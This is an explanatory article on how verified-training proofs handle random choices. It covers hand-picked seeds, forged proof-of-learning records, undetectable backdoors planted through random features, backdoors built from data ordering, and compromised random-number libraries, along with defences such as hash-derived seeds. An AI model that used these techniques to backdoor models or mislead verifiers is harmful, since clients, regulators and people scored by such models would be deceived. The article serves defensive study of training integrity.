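# Public randomness for weight initialization and minibatch sampling in verified training

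## What does a proof of training say about random choices?

A proof of training is a cryptographic certificate that a machine-learning model came from running a stated training procedure on particular data. The trainer produces the model and the proof, and a verifier, such as a regulator, a customer or a court, checks the proof. Nearly every modern training procedure makes random choices, which require random bits. A trainer that supplies these bits itself can run the procedure many times, keep the model it likes best and prove only that run. The proposed remedy is public randomness, meaning bits that anyone can check and that the trainer could neither choose nor predict when it committed to its data.

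### Where randomness enters training

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from some initial weights and improves them by gradient descent. At each step the trainer works out how the model's error would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Doing this over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so each step uses a small group of examples, a minibatch. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step as

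W_i = W_{i−1} − η · ∇L̂_{i−1}

where W_i stands for the weights after step i, L̂ for the average error on the minibatch, ∇ for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. One pass through the data is an epoch, and a run of E epochs with S steps each takes T = E·S steps.

This loop involves several kinds of random choices, which together make up the training randomness. The initial weights usually come from a uniform or Gaussian distribution centred on zero, whose spread depends on the size of the neighbouring layers. A random shuffle usually sets the data order, which is which examples share a minibatch and when the trainer uses them. Many procedures also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, or augmentation, which randomly alters examples, for instance by cropping or flipping an image. Differentially private training adds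 random noise to the gradients so that no single person's record leaves a recognisable trace in the model.

In practice the bits come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short random string, the seed, into a long stream. A cryptographic generator is designed so that no feasible computation can distinguish the stream from truly random bits. The training program reads the stream in a fixed order, first for the initial weights, then for the first shuffle and so on, so the same seed always gives the same choices. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) generates its minibatches this way so that a trainer and a verifier who both run an epoch get exactly the same result. *Training Witnesses* (2026) formalizes the idea by defining each training step as a deterministic function of the weights, the optimizer's state, the data and the seeds.

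Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on how the chip schedules its work, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang put the overhead of forcing bit-exact repeatability at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 processors. Once the trainer enforces this repeatability, the final weights W depend only on the procedure, the data D and the seed r, so W = Train(D; r).

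Changing r produces a different model, and no seed is the right one. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) raise this as an objection to the most obvious check, retraining the model and comparing the results, because two honest runs from different initial weights end with different but equally valid parameters.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. From hash functions one can build commitments. A commitment is a short value that the trainer publishes and that fixes a file without revealing it: the trainer cannot later substitute another file (the commitment is binding), and readers of the value learn nothing about the contents (it is hiding). For a large dataset the trainer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and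 goes on until one value remains, the root of a Merkle tree. It can later show that a single record belongs to the dataset by revealing that record and a short chain of hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the trainer publish, before training,

h = H( H(specification) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(w₀) )

where H is the hash function, ‖ joins strings together and w₀ stands for the initial weights. The specification stays private. It describes one complete training step and includes the shuffling seed and a master seed for the other random choices.

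A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing the witness, which is the secret information that makes it true. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties of these proofs. Completeness means an honest prover can always get a proof of a true statement accepted. Soundness means a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

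In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the witness contains the data, the random choices and the weights, and the verifier sees only commitments. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues) formally defined these proofs and presented a system for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended them to an image network with about 10 million weights. Its prover takes 15 minutes per training step. The verifier takes 130 milliseconds and the proof is 1.63 megabytes, however long the training run.

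### The statement behind the proof

Garg and colleagues describe training as a public algorithm that takes data and randomness and returns a model. With c_D, c_r and c_W for the commitments to data, randomness and weights, the proved statement reads:

there exist data D, randomness r and weights W, matching c_D, c_r and c_W, such that W = Train(D; r).

(Strictly, the trainer proves that it knows such values. Many strings share any given hash, so bare existence would mean little.)

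The important words are "there exist". Fix the data, and let W_r be the model that seed r produces. The statement is then true of every pair (r, W_r), because each W_r really is the output of training on D with seed r. A trainer that goes through a thousand seeds, picks its favourite and only then publishes commitments has a true statement to prove. Completeness guarantees that the verifier accepts it. Soundness has no bearing on the matter, since it concerns false statements only. The formal definition in Garg and colleagues' paper has exactly this shape. It considers any commitment to any pair of data and randomness, and asks that no efficient adversary can pass off a model other than the one which that pair yields. The randomness needs no particular distribution, and a hand-picked string satisfies the definition as well as a tossed one. (The same goes for D, which the trainer usually picks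 too.)

The zero-knowledge property that protects the trainer's secrets also prevents a verifier from detecting in the proof that the seed was hand-picked. The definition requires a simulator, an algorithm that has access to neither the data nor the randomness and still produces commitments and a proof that nobody can feasibly tell from real ones. This must hold for every choice of data and randomness, so nobody can feasibly tell the proof for a hand-picked seed from the proof for a fairly drawn one, since both look like the simulator's output.

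Much of the work on verified training was designed to catch other kinds of cheating, so none of this is a flaw in the proof systems. Jia and colleagues, for instance, consider a thief who claims to have trained a model that someone else trained. The trainer's private random choices help against the thief, who does not have them. They become a problem when the trainer is the one under suspicion.

### A lender with many seeds

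Garg and colleagues motivate their definition partly with the case of a company that sells loan decisions, faces allegations of unfairness, and has to show that it followed the required procedure without opening its customers' files. Suppose such a lender trains a credit model under a procedure that its regulator has approved. The finished model must pass a fairness test, which requires that the approval rates of two groups in a fixed file of test applicants differ by no more than an agreed margin. With this data and this procedure, 1 seed in 200 gives a model that passes. Those models pass by luck, because their errors happen to balance on this file, and nothing in the data or the method makes them fairer. The lender trains until it finds such a seed, deletes the failures, commits to the data, the seed and the weights, and proves the run. Every part of the proof is truthful, but the regulator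 would be wrong to conclude from it that the approved procedure tends to give models that pass.

The time needed for a proof does not stop the lender from trying many seeds, because it only has to prove the run it keeps. For logistic regression on a dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, Garg and colleagues report that training takes about 1 second in ordinary hardware arithmetic and about 11.5 seconds in the arithmetic that the proof requires. Proving takes 518 seconds for the training and 3,690 seconds for checks on the data, excluding a preparatory phase that they did not time. Two hundred training runs in the slower arithmetic would therefore take about 38 minutes, and the single proof about 70 minutes. Logistic regression depends on its seed much less than a deep network does, so these figures show how long repeated attempts take but not how much they improve the lender's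 chances of getting a lucky model.

A model found by searching over seeds may pass the regulator's test by luck, and because the test file is only a sample of applicants, that result need not carry over to the next sample. If the test captured everything the regulator cares about, the search would be ordinary model selection, and perhaps welcome. Proving every training step of a large language model takes too much computation, so Liang and colleagues instead prove how the committed weights perform on test sequences that the auditor picks only after the trainer has committed. With this method, a lender that had searched for a seed against the old file would have its model tested on applicants it had not seen. This protects claims about the finished model, but not claims about the procedure, such as "this is what the approved method normally produces".

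### Used, fixed, fairly drawn

"The randomness was fine" can mean at least three things, and proofs of training differ in which of them they deliver:

- The run used r as declared: every random choice in it follows from r by the stated rule.
- The trainer fixed r in advance, before the run that it declares and proves began.
- Somebody or something drew r fairly, so that every seed had the same chance and the trainer had no say in the outcome.

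A proof of training can by itself establish that random choices were used as declared, provided that the statement being proved includes the step from seed to choices. If the initial weights and minibatches enter the proof as free inputs, the proof shows only that the run used them, and the trainer could have picked them at will without using a generator. This freedom allows much more than the lender's search. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a public seed and the step number together determine which examples the trainer samples. The system also has a private mode, in which the seed is part of the witness and the trainer never reveals it. This keeps the sampling consistent with one seed, but the trainer could still have tried others first.

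Fixing r in advance requires a commitment with a reliable date. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes a method by which a trainer verifiably commits to its seed before training. This stops the trainer from changing the seed once the declared run has started, but the lender can still search in private first, publish a genuinely dated commitment to the winning seed, and then repeat the winning run as though for the first time. SciCheck deliberately leaves this possibility open. Its scientists explore freely, post a full description of one candidate run to a public ledger, and train under it. Nguyen and colleagues state that they verify the posted run, not how the scientist arrived at it. That seems reasonable for research, where nobody knows the right settings beforehand. The ledger keeps every posted attempt with its verdict, so readers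 can count the public failures but not the attempts that the scientist never posted.

A fair draw needs a source of randomness that the trainer does not control. Garg and colleagues remark that the verifier could generate the randomness to prevent a malicious choice, and that their protocols adapt directly to this, but their definition does not require it. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* derives its seeds from the previous block of a blockchain, a public record that many parties extend one block at a time.

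A fair draw is also not enough on its own. A lender that may ask for a new fair seed whenever it dislikes the old one can still choose the seed it prefers. And publishing a fair seed has no effect if the proof allows the trainer to use other bits. The lender's original proof establishes use as declared. A dated commitment to the seed before the declared run would add prior fixing, even though the lender already knew from its private search which model that seed produces. The seed would still not have been drawn fairly.

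### Audit challenges

Verified training also involves audit challenges, the randomly chosen positions in a run that a verifier checks. These are easy to confuse with the training randomness. Checking an entire run takes a lot of computation, so many schemes check a sample. In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the trainer logs intermediate weights and the minibatches between them, and the verifier re-executes a selection of steps. SciCheck has the trainer commit to its checkpoints after every epoch, then re-executes k segments chosen with randomness that did not exist at the time of the commitment, such as the hash of the next block. *OVIG* (2026) likewise assumes that the intervals are selected after the trainer has finished and posted its commitments, and that the trainer cannot predict the selection.

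In a footnote, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues distinguish the training randomness, which determines how the run goes, from the auditor's seed, which selects the committed positions that the trainer must open. A trainer needs its training seed before it can start, but it must not learn the audit seed until it has committed to the work under inspection. Otherwise, it could do the inspected parts honestly and invent the rest.

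Unpredictable audit challenges are good at catching invented or altered work. Nguyen and colleagues show that if a share s of a run's segments is fabricated, k random checks catch the fraud with probability at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, provided the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed to the run. With a tenth of the segments fabricated and 20 checks, the bound is about 88 percent. The lender fabricated nothing, so s is zero and the formula gives zero for any k. An auditor who re-executed every step would find each of them correct.

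## What can a trainer do if it picks the random choices itself?

The lender in the example above only searched among ordinary seeds. If a trainer's proof takes the random choices as free inputs, the trainer can instead compute choices that serve its purpose and enter them directly. Most of the research on this is about other attackers, such as a thief with a stolen model, a contractor who trains on a client's behalf, or an intruder in the data pipeline, but a dishonest trainer usually has at least as much access as any of them.

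### Starting weights that only look random

Jia and colleagues worried that a thief could use the choice of initial weights to claim a stolen model. The thief could train the model for a few more steps, log those steps truthfully, and claim that the run began from a random initialization that happened to equal the victim's final weights. Every logged step would match when re-executed. Jia and colleagues therefore accept only two kinds of start. If the run continued from an earlier model, the trainer must also supply a proof for that model and for each model before it. If the run began from scratch, the trainer names its initialization method from a public list, and the verifier tests whether each layer's weights look like a draw from that method's distribution.

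They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two curves. For any number x, let F_n(x) be the share of the layer's n weights that are no larger than x, and let F(x) be the share that the prescribed distribution predicts. The test looks at the widest gap between the curves:

D = max over x of |F_n(x) − F(x)|

The verifier uses D and n to compute a p-value, the probability that an honest draw would produce a gap at least this wide. If any layer's p-value falls below a chosen level, the verifier rejects the initial weights.

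The test detects training very early. Jia and colleagues applied it at the 1 percent level to networks learning CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. At least one layer failed after 7 steps on average for CIFAR-10 and after a single step for CIFAR-100, when both networks were still about as accurate as guessing. Their full run has 78,000 steps, so a stolen finished model has no realistic chance of passing as a fresh start. However, with 20 independent layers, each tested at the 1 percent level, about 18 percent of honest starts also fail in at least one layer unless the verifier corrects for the number of tests. A trainer that fails therefore has a plausible reason to draw new starting weights.

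The trouble is that F_n depends only on which values occur in a layer. It ignores where they sit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, exploited this with a simple rearrangement. Their attacker draws the required number of values honestly from the prescribed distribution, then puts the largest value where the target model has its largest weight, the second largest where the target has its second largest, and so on. Suppose the target weights are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1, and the honest draw is −0.2, 0.05 and 0.3. In the order drawn, the squared distance to the target is about 1.45. Rearranged to 0.3, −0.2 and 0.05, the same values are at a squared distance of about 0.40. The test returns the same p-value for both arrangements, because both contain the same numbers. (In a network with several layers, the attacker has to rearrange within each layer,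 since the prescribed spread differs between layers.)

Zhang and colleagues used the arranged start as part of a larger forgery. Jia and colleagues' scheme accepts any re-executed result within a tolerance δ of the logged one, to allow for hardware rounding. The forger creates evenly spaced checkpoints between its start and the stolen model, each within δ of the next, and alters the training images slightly so that a training step on them barely changes the weights. On CIFAR-10, forged records with between about 1,000 and 4,000 steps passed and took less time to make than an honest run.

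Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this forgery works only with generous settings. It assumed checkpoints 100 steps apart and a tolerance of 0.1 on a normalized scale, and on CIFAR-100 it no longer converged when they cut both by a factor of ten. They then presented an attack that needs much less computation. The forger declares a learning rate close to zero, so that no data can move the weights by more than the tolerance, and then only has to compute the line of checkpoints. That line can begin at ordinary random weights, which pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so tightening the test would not have made the scheme secure, even though it was too loose to detect Zhang and colleagues' arrangement. Fang and colleagues could stop all the attacks they knew of by scaling the tolerance to the size of each step, but they could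 not prove that this rule is secure.

An exact proof of training, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a countermeasure, rules out forged steps because it has no tolerance to exploit. But it takes the initial weights as given, so the trainer can still choose their arrangement. A layer of 10,000 weights has 10,000! possible arrangements, or about 2^118,000, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives the same result for all of them. It is hard to say how much a trainer could gain this way under an exact proof, because Zhang and colleagues' experiments also relied on the tolerance and on altered images.

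### Backdoors in the random numbers

A verifier could test more than the spread of the values, for example by looking for suspicious correlations between weights. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that for some models no feasible test would be thorough enough.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays an outside provider to train its loan classifier. The provider returns an accurate model, then secretly sells a service that tells loan applicants how to change a few insignificant digits of their application so that the model approves it. The paper defines a backdoor as two algorithms. One trains a model and also produces a secret key. The other takes the key and any input, and returns a very similar input on which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable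 if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. The white-box version of this definition is stronger than the black-box version because it lets the detector inspect every weight instead of only querying the model.

Their white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a method by Rahimi and Recht that combines a random first layer with a learned second one. With m features, the classifier is

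h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) ), summed over i = 1, …, m

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each g_i is a list of d random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b_i is a random shift. The trainer does not change g_i and b_i after drawing them, and learns only the output weights w_i from the data.

Honestly sampled g_i are spread the same way in every direction. A dishonest trainer picks a secret direction and draws the g_i so that they cluster around evenly spaced values along it but look Gaussian in all other directions. With the right spacing, adding one fixed vector (the key) to any input shifts the argument of every cosine by nearly half a period. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term of the sum changes sign, and the decision flips. This works for any output weights that training produces, even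 if the trainer uses a learning method designed to resist manipulated inputs.

The bunching is visible to anyone who looks along the right direction. In high dimensions there are far too many directions to try, and the proof rests on the assumption that no clever method does substantially better. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a problem named Continuous Learning With Errors. An algorithm receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector. Either z is uniformly random between 0 and 1, or

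z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

with a secret direction s, a scale γ and a little noise e. The algorithm has to work out which of the two it is facing. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had shown that this is as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on the difficulty of that task. An efficient detector for the backdoor would therefore break this cryptography too. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input, Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction under a different hardness assumption, that of finding a faint sparse pattern in random data.

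The changes to the input that trigger the backdoor can be small. Ordinary classifiers also have inputs where a slight change flips the answer, but in the theory that Goldwasser and colleagues cite, that change has to be on the order of √d for an input of d numbers. With the backdoor, a change of about d^ε is enough, and the trainer can choose any ε above zero. For an input of 10,000 numbers and an ε of one quarter, that is 10 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

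Now suppose the bank demands a proof of training. The provider ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and changed only the random numbers, so the proof passes verification, as it did for the lender. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a client who verifies the computation without certifying the randomness can still end up with a backdoored model. Publishing the random numbers afterwards does not help, because even a detector given those numbers cannot distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Testing the finished model on fresh data, as Liang and colleagues do, does not help either, because the altered inputs almost never appear in ordinary data.

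Goldwasser and colleagues see three ways to certify the randomness. The verifier can supply it, the trainer can prove that it sampled correctly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, can generate it by a joint coin-flipping protocol. They caution that proving takes the trainer considerably more work than training, and that the approach suits a client who knows the procedure and only lacks the computers. If the client is also paying for expertise, the provider also chooses the procedure, and certified randomness then gives the client much less assurance.

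Another defence, which needs no certification, is to add random noise to each input before classifying it and to average the answers. If the noise is larger than the change to the input that triggers the backdoor, it masks that change. But a provider that knows the noise level in advance can build a backdoor triggered by a larger change, so Goldwasser and colleagues advise caution.

The result is limited evidence about present-day systems, and its authors call it a proof of concept. Random-feature models never train their first layer, whereas deep networks keep adjusting all their weights, and they leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that adjustment. The backdoor is also easy to copy, since the same vector works on every input and anyone who sees one input before and after the change can compute it. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random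 Fourier Features* (2026) turns the construction into working code, also for random features rather than deep networks.

The same paper also implies a less subtle attack on deep networks. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a backdoor to any finished classifier by building in a check for digital signatures, so that an input carrying a valid signature triggers the answer the attacker wants. A proof of training rules out adding the backdoor afterwards, because the altered weights would no longer equal Train(D; r). But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that every network has an equivalent one of similar size, with one extra layer, on which the gradient of any loss function is zero, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. If the proof accepted any initial weights, a trainer could start from a backdoored network of this kind, run every prescribed step correctly, and finish with the same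 network. The prescribed architecture would need room for the construction, and training would have to use only plain gradient descent, since a rule that shrinks all weights a little at each step would disturb it. Such initial weights would hardly look like a Gaussian draw, so in this case even the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would probably detect the attack.

### The order of the data

Minibatch gradient descent assumes that each minibatch is a random sample, so that its gradient equals the gradient over the whole dataset on average and the errors of individual minibatches tend to cancel. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who picks the samples to do harm, without adding or altering any examples.

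The possible effect of the order shows up in an expansion of one epoch. Let θ₁ be the weights at its beginning, L̂_j the average error on minibatch j, and N the number of minibatches. After the epoch the weights are

θ_{N+1} = θ₁ − η Σ_j ∇L̂_j(θ₁) + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} ∇∇L̂_j(θ₁) ∇L̂_k(θ₁) + smaller terms

The η term is the same for every order of a given set of minibatches. The η² term changes with the order because it pairs each minibatch with the ones before it. This term grows with the square of the learning rate, and Shumailov and colleagues found that the attacks work only if the learning rate is high enough.

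In the experiments, the attacker sorts by loss because computing the η² term directly takes too much computation. It observes the data for one epoch and trains a small stand-in model on it. From the second epoch on, it ranks the data by the stand-in's loss and feeds it to the real model from low to high, from high to low, or in one of two patterns that alternate between the extremes. One variant reorders whole minibatches without changing their contents, and another sorts individual examples, which changes how they are grouped into minibatches. Each example still appears once per epoch. The targets were a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and a small text classifier on AG News, a collection of news articles labeled by topic. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the range over the four sorting patterns.

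| Data order | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Whole minibatches sorted | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Individual examples sorted | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |

The last row understates the damage to the image classifiers, because Shumailov and colleagues report each model at its best epoch. When the attacker sorted individual images, that was always the first epoch, before the reordering began. In nearly all later epochs, these models did no better than guessing. Sorting whole minibatches did less harm, but the harm was harder to notice during training, because the CIFAR-100 models reached 100 percent accuracy on their training images while getting barely half of the test images right. The text classifier lost no accuracy when the attacker moved only whole minibatches. The CIFAR-10 runs used the Adam optimizer with a learning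 rate of 0.1, a hundred times the default, which probably made them more sensitive to order than typical runs.

A trainer rarely wants to ruin its own model, so the backdoor experiments matter more for verified training. In these, the attacker starts with a poisoned minibatch, for example images with a small added pattern and a false label, but does not train on it. It searches the genuine data for examples whose combined gradient is close to that of the poisoned minibatch, and trains on those instead. A training step depends on the examples only through their gradient, so the model learns nearly the same thing. Sampling candidates at random worked well enough, and Shumailov and colleagues expect the method to improve with larger datasets, which offer more gradients to choose from.

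In tests on CIFAR-10 with a VGG16 network, an ordinary backdoor, trained on altered images, responded to its trigger 99 percent of the time. An attacker who used only genuine images reached 91 percent (± 13) when it could see the model's weights and 68 percent (± 19) when it worked from a stand-in model. The wide margins mean that some attempts went much worse than others. A trainer can always see its own model's weights, so the first case applies to it.

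A verifier who only re-executes the steps from a record of the minibatches does not detect any of this. In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the trainer signs the examples used at each step, which stops it from naming different ones later, but the scheme does not check how the trainer selected them. A verifier could require every epoch to use every example exactly once. This would hinder attacks that repeat some examples and omit others, but both kinds of sorting would still pass.

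Choosing the order of the data gives a trainer less control over the exact final weights. Fang and colleagues considered a thief who wants to reach a stolen model's exact weights through honest training steps from a fresh start. For each example in the training set, they took one step on that example alone and measured whether the weights moved closer to the target. None of the steps moved them closer, either from fresh weights or after 200 epochs of preparatory training. Since a minibatch's update is the average of its examples' updates, they judge that reordering is unlikely to reproduce a given model. This does not strictly follow, because an average of several updates can move the weights closer to the target even if no single update does. Still, steering a model towards some behaviour is far from steering it to one particular set of weights, and only the former has worked in these experiments.

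Later work extended the order attacks from overall accuracy to fairness. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) cites an attack in which the order of the data lowers a model's accuracy for particular groups of people. This matters for the lender's fairness test because, if an order can be chosen to widen the gap between two groups, one might also be chosen to narrow it temporarily for an inspection.

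### The generator as a point of attack

Training programs ordinarily use random numbers from a library to set initial weights and choose minibatches, so whoever controls the library controls all the random choices. Prabhu and colleagues surveyed the major machine-learning frameworks and found that generators and seeding rules differ between frameworks, and sometimes between types of hardware within one framework. Some software takes its seed from a fixed string or the system clock. Some uses generators that are not cryptographically secure to produce the noise in differentially private training. An outsider who can predict that noise can subtract it and try to reconstruct private records.

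They separate weaknesses that already exist, such as poor seeding, from supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a library that others install. Their catalogue of what a compromised generator could do draws mainly on earlier papers and covers most of the training randomness:

- Skewed initial weights can slow the training down or lower the final accuracy.
- Chosen dropout masks can keep a model from learning certain classes.
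- Chosen augmentations can plant a backdoor that leaves overall accuracy intact.
- Altered noise in a robustness test can make a fragile model look certified.

As a defence, they built RNGGuard, which scans a library's source code for calls to random functions and replaces insecure ones with secure versions while the program runs. It can also run statistical tests on the numbers during training, which works when the source code is not fully available. In their measurements on the PyTorch framework, replacing the functions caused a moderate slowdown and continuous testing caused a significant one. Testing selectively and in the background could reduce the slowdown from testing.

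RNGGuard protects an honest engineer against a bad library, but it gives a verifier little protection against a dishonest trainer, who can leave it out. Its statistical tests would also miss a planted distribution of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues constructed. The survey is still useful for deciding what a proof of training should cover. If the seed comes from the clock, the trainer can choose it by choosing when to start the program. Good random bits are also not enough, because the software has to convert uniform numbers into Gaussian ones before it can use them as weights. The usual method takes two uniform numbers u₀ and u₁ and computes √(−2 ln u₀) · cos(2πu₁). Prabhu and colleagues point out that errors in this conversion can distort the result even when the generator is sound. A trainer could distort it on purpose by feeding a fair seed into its own conversion.

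### What the trainer has to control

The attacks differ a good deal in how much the trainer must have in its hands.

| Attack | Random choices the trainer sets | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Arranged initial weights (Zhang and colleagues) | The position of each weight within its layer | The target model, altered data and a tolerance in the check |
| A start that training cannot change (from Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem) | Every initial weight | An architecture with room for it, and no test of the start |
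| Planted random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The distribution of the features | A model that never trains those features |
| Sorted data (Shumailov and colleagues) | The data order | Losses from the model or from a stand-in |
| Order-based backdoor (Shumailov and colleagues) | Which examples enter each minibatch | Gradients from the model or from a stand-in |
| Compromised generator (Prabhu and colleagues) | Whatever the library supplies | Control of the library or knowledge of its weaknesses |

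Planted features and sorted data are hard for a proof of training to handle because the trainer leaves the data itself unchanged and performs every step correctly. Committing to the data or checking the arithmetic more strictly doesn't help against either.

These attacks all require many free choices. Writing down a single shuffle of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 takes about 700,000 bits. A 256-bit seed can produce only a tiny fraction of all shuffles, and almost certainly none that sorts the images by loss. The same goes for planted features and arranged weights. If the proof forces every random choice to follow from one short seed, through a generator and a conversion that both sides have fixed, the trainer can no longer set its choices directly and can only try different seeds, as the lender did. Computing the seed from a hash of the committed data is one way to restrict that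 search too.

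## How is a seed computed from a commitment to the data?

Taking the seed from a hash of the data adapts a technique that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. In many proof protocols, the prover commits to something, the verifier replies with a random message called the challenge, and the prover has to answer it. The commitment must come first, because a prover who knew the challenge beforehand could prepare a commitment that makes a false statement look true. Fiat and Shamir replaced the verifier's message with a hash of the prover's commitment. The prover still cannot know the challenge before settling on a commitment, because until then it has nothing to hash, and anyone can repeat the hash to check the challenge.

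In training, the committed data serves as the prover's commitment, and the seed serves as the challenge. The trainer hashes its data to get the seed, expands the seed into its random choices, and trains. It doesn't need a verifier to be present at the start or an outside source of random bits.

Cryptographers usually analyse such constructions by treating the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary public table with an independent random entry for every possible input. The only way to learn an entry is to look it up. Under this assumption, a trainer cannot start from a seed it likes and work backwards to a dataset that produces it, but it can look up as many entries as it has time for.

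### From the dataset to the initial weights and the data order

Choi and colleagues compute the seed as

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ s_rand )

where d₁ to d_a are the examples in the dataset and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. A public generator G_r expands s into the initial weights, W₀ = G_r(s). Another, G_p, expands it into a permutation of the examples, S = G_p(s), which sets the data order. For a run with several epochs, G_p can repeat the examples. The trainer leaves out the last n_v examples of the permutation, and these become the validation set, on which one measures how well the model handles data it has not trained on. The trainer therefore cannot hand-pick the validation set either.

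This scheme is not zero-knowledge, because the verifier receives the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier recomputes s and rejects the run if W₀ differs from G_r(s). This check is much stricter than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test because the initial weights must match specific values, rather than just look random. An attacker who rearranges honestly drawn values to resemble a stolen model would fail it. For this step the verifier needs only the hashes of the examples, and Choi and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree to let the trainer reveal only the examples that other checks require.

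Changing one bit of one training example gives an unrelated seed. In ASCII, "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit, but their SHA-256 hashes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. The original and new seeds produce initial weights and data orders that have no more in common than two independent random draws.

Choi and colleagues rely on the seed's dependence on the data to guard against a trainer that used forbidden data and wants to present a clean dataset that leads to the same weights. The trainer might craft examples whose gradients push the weights towards their target values. To craft an example, it has to know the weights at the point in training when the example is used. But those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the crafted examples, so each correction to the data changes the training run. Choi and colleagues concede that this argument would not cover examples that push the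 weights the same way whatever their current values, but they know of no way to make such examples.

If the data arrives in instalments, the trainer can compute a new seed for each one, as long as each instalment is large enough that nobody can search through its possible orders. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, because the data is generated during the run and so cannot be hashed beforehand.

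### Testing the order from what the model memorized

The verifier can compare initial weights exactly, but without repeating the whole run it cannot check the data order in the same way. Choi and colleagues instead use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. They measure how strongly a model with weights W has memorized an example d by

M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation set) − (loss on d)

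and they look at how much this value jumps between two checkpoints:

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1})

Researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorization of examples was strongest at the first checkpoint after it trained on them, then faded. This pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a random data order instead of the true one. The Pythia language models also showed the pattern, more clearly in the model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million.

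To test the order, the verifier estimates the median jump at a checkpoint over the whole training set. It then samples examples that S assigns to the segment just before this checkpoint and counts how many jumped by more than the median. If the trainer used some other order, each sampled example has an even chance of lying above the median, so the probability that at least 65 of 100 do is about 0.2 percent. The verifier can also pool the counts from all checkpoints. Choi and colleagues put the computation for their new tests at 1.3 percent of the training run if the verifier samples one example in a hundred.

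The test shows only which segment an example belonged to, so the trainer has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch. The test would also miss a trainer who sorted the examples within each segment by loss, because no example would move to another segment. Choi and colleagues did not try this attack, but each segment in their GPT-2 run contains 1,000 minibatches that could be sorted this way. The verifier would notice only in segments that it retrains in the prescribed order, which are those that look odd and a random sample of the others. Memorization also appears weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. An exact proof of training doesn't need the test, because it can compare every minibatch with S.

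### How often does a fair start lead to chosen weights?

A forger might also keep its false dataset fixed and try many seeds, looking for one that leads to the weights it has to explain. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for ordinary deep networks.

A network's outputs stay the same if the b units in a hidden layer are renumbered and their incoming and outgoing weights are moved with them. The network therefore has b! versions that compute the same function with differently arranged weights. For b = 1,000, that is more than 10^2,500 versions.

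If gradient descent takes the starting weights W₀ to the final weights W_f, it takes a renumbered W₀ to W_f renumbered in the same way. The common initialization methods give both starts the same probability, so all the renumbered versions of W_f are equally likely results. Suppose that k of these versions lie more than 2r from one another. By the triangle inequality, at most one of them can lie within r of the forger's target, so each attempt has at most a 1/k chance of success. If k is anywhere near the total number of versions, the forger can't feasibly try enough seeds to reach the target.

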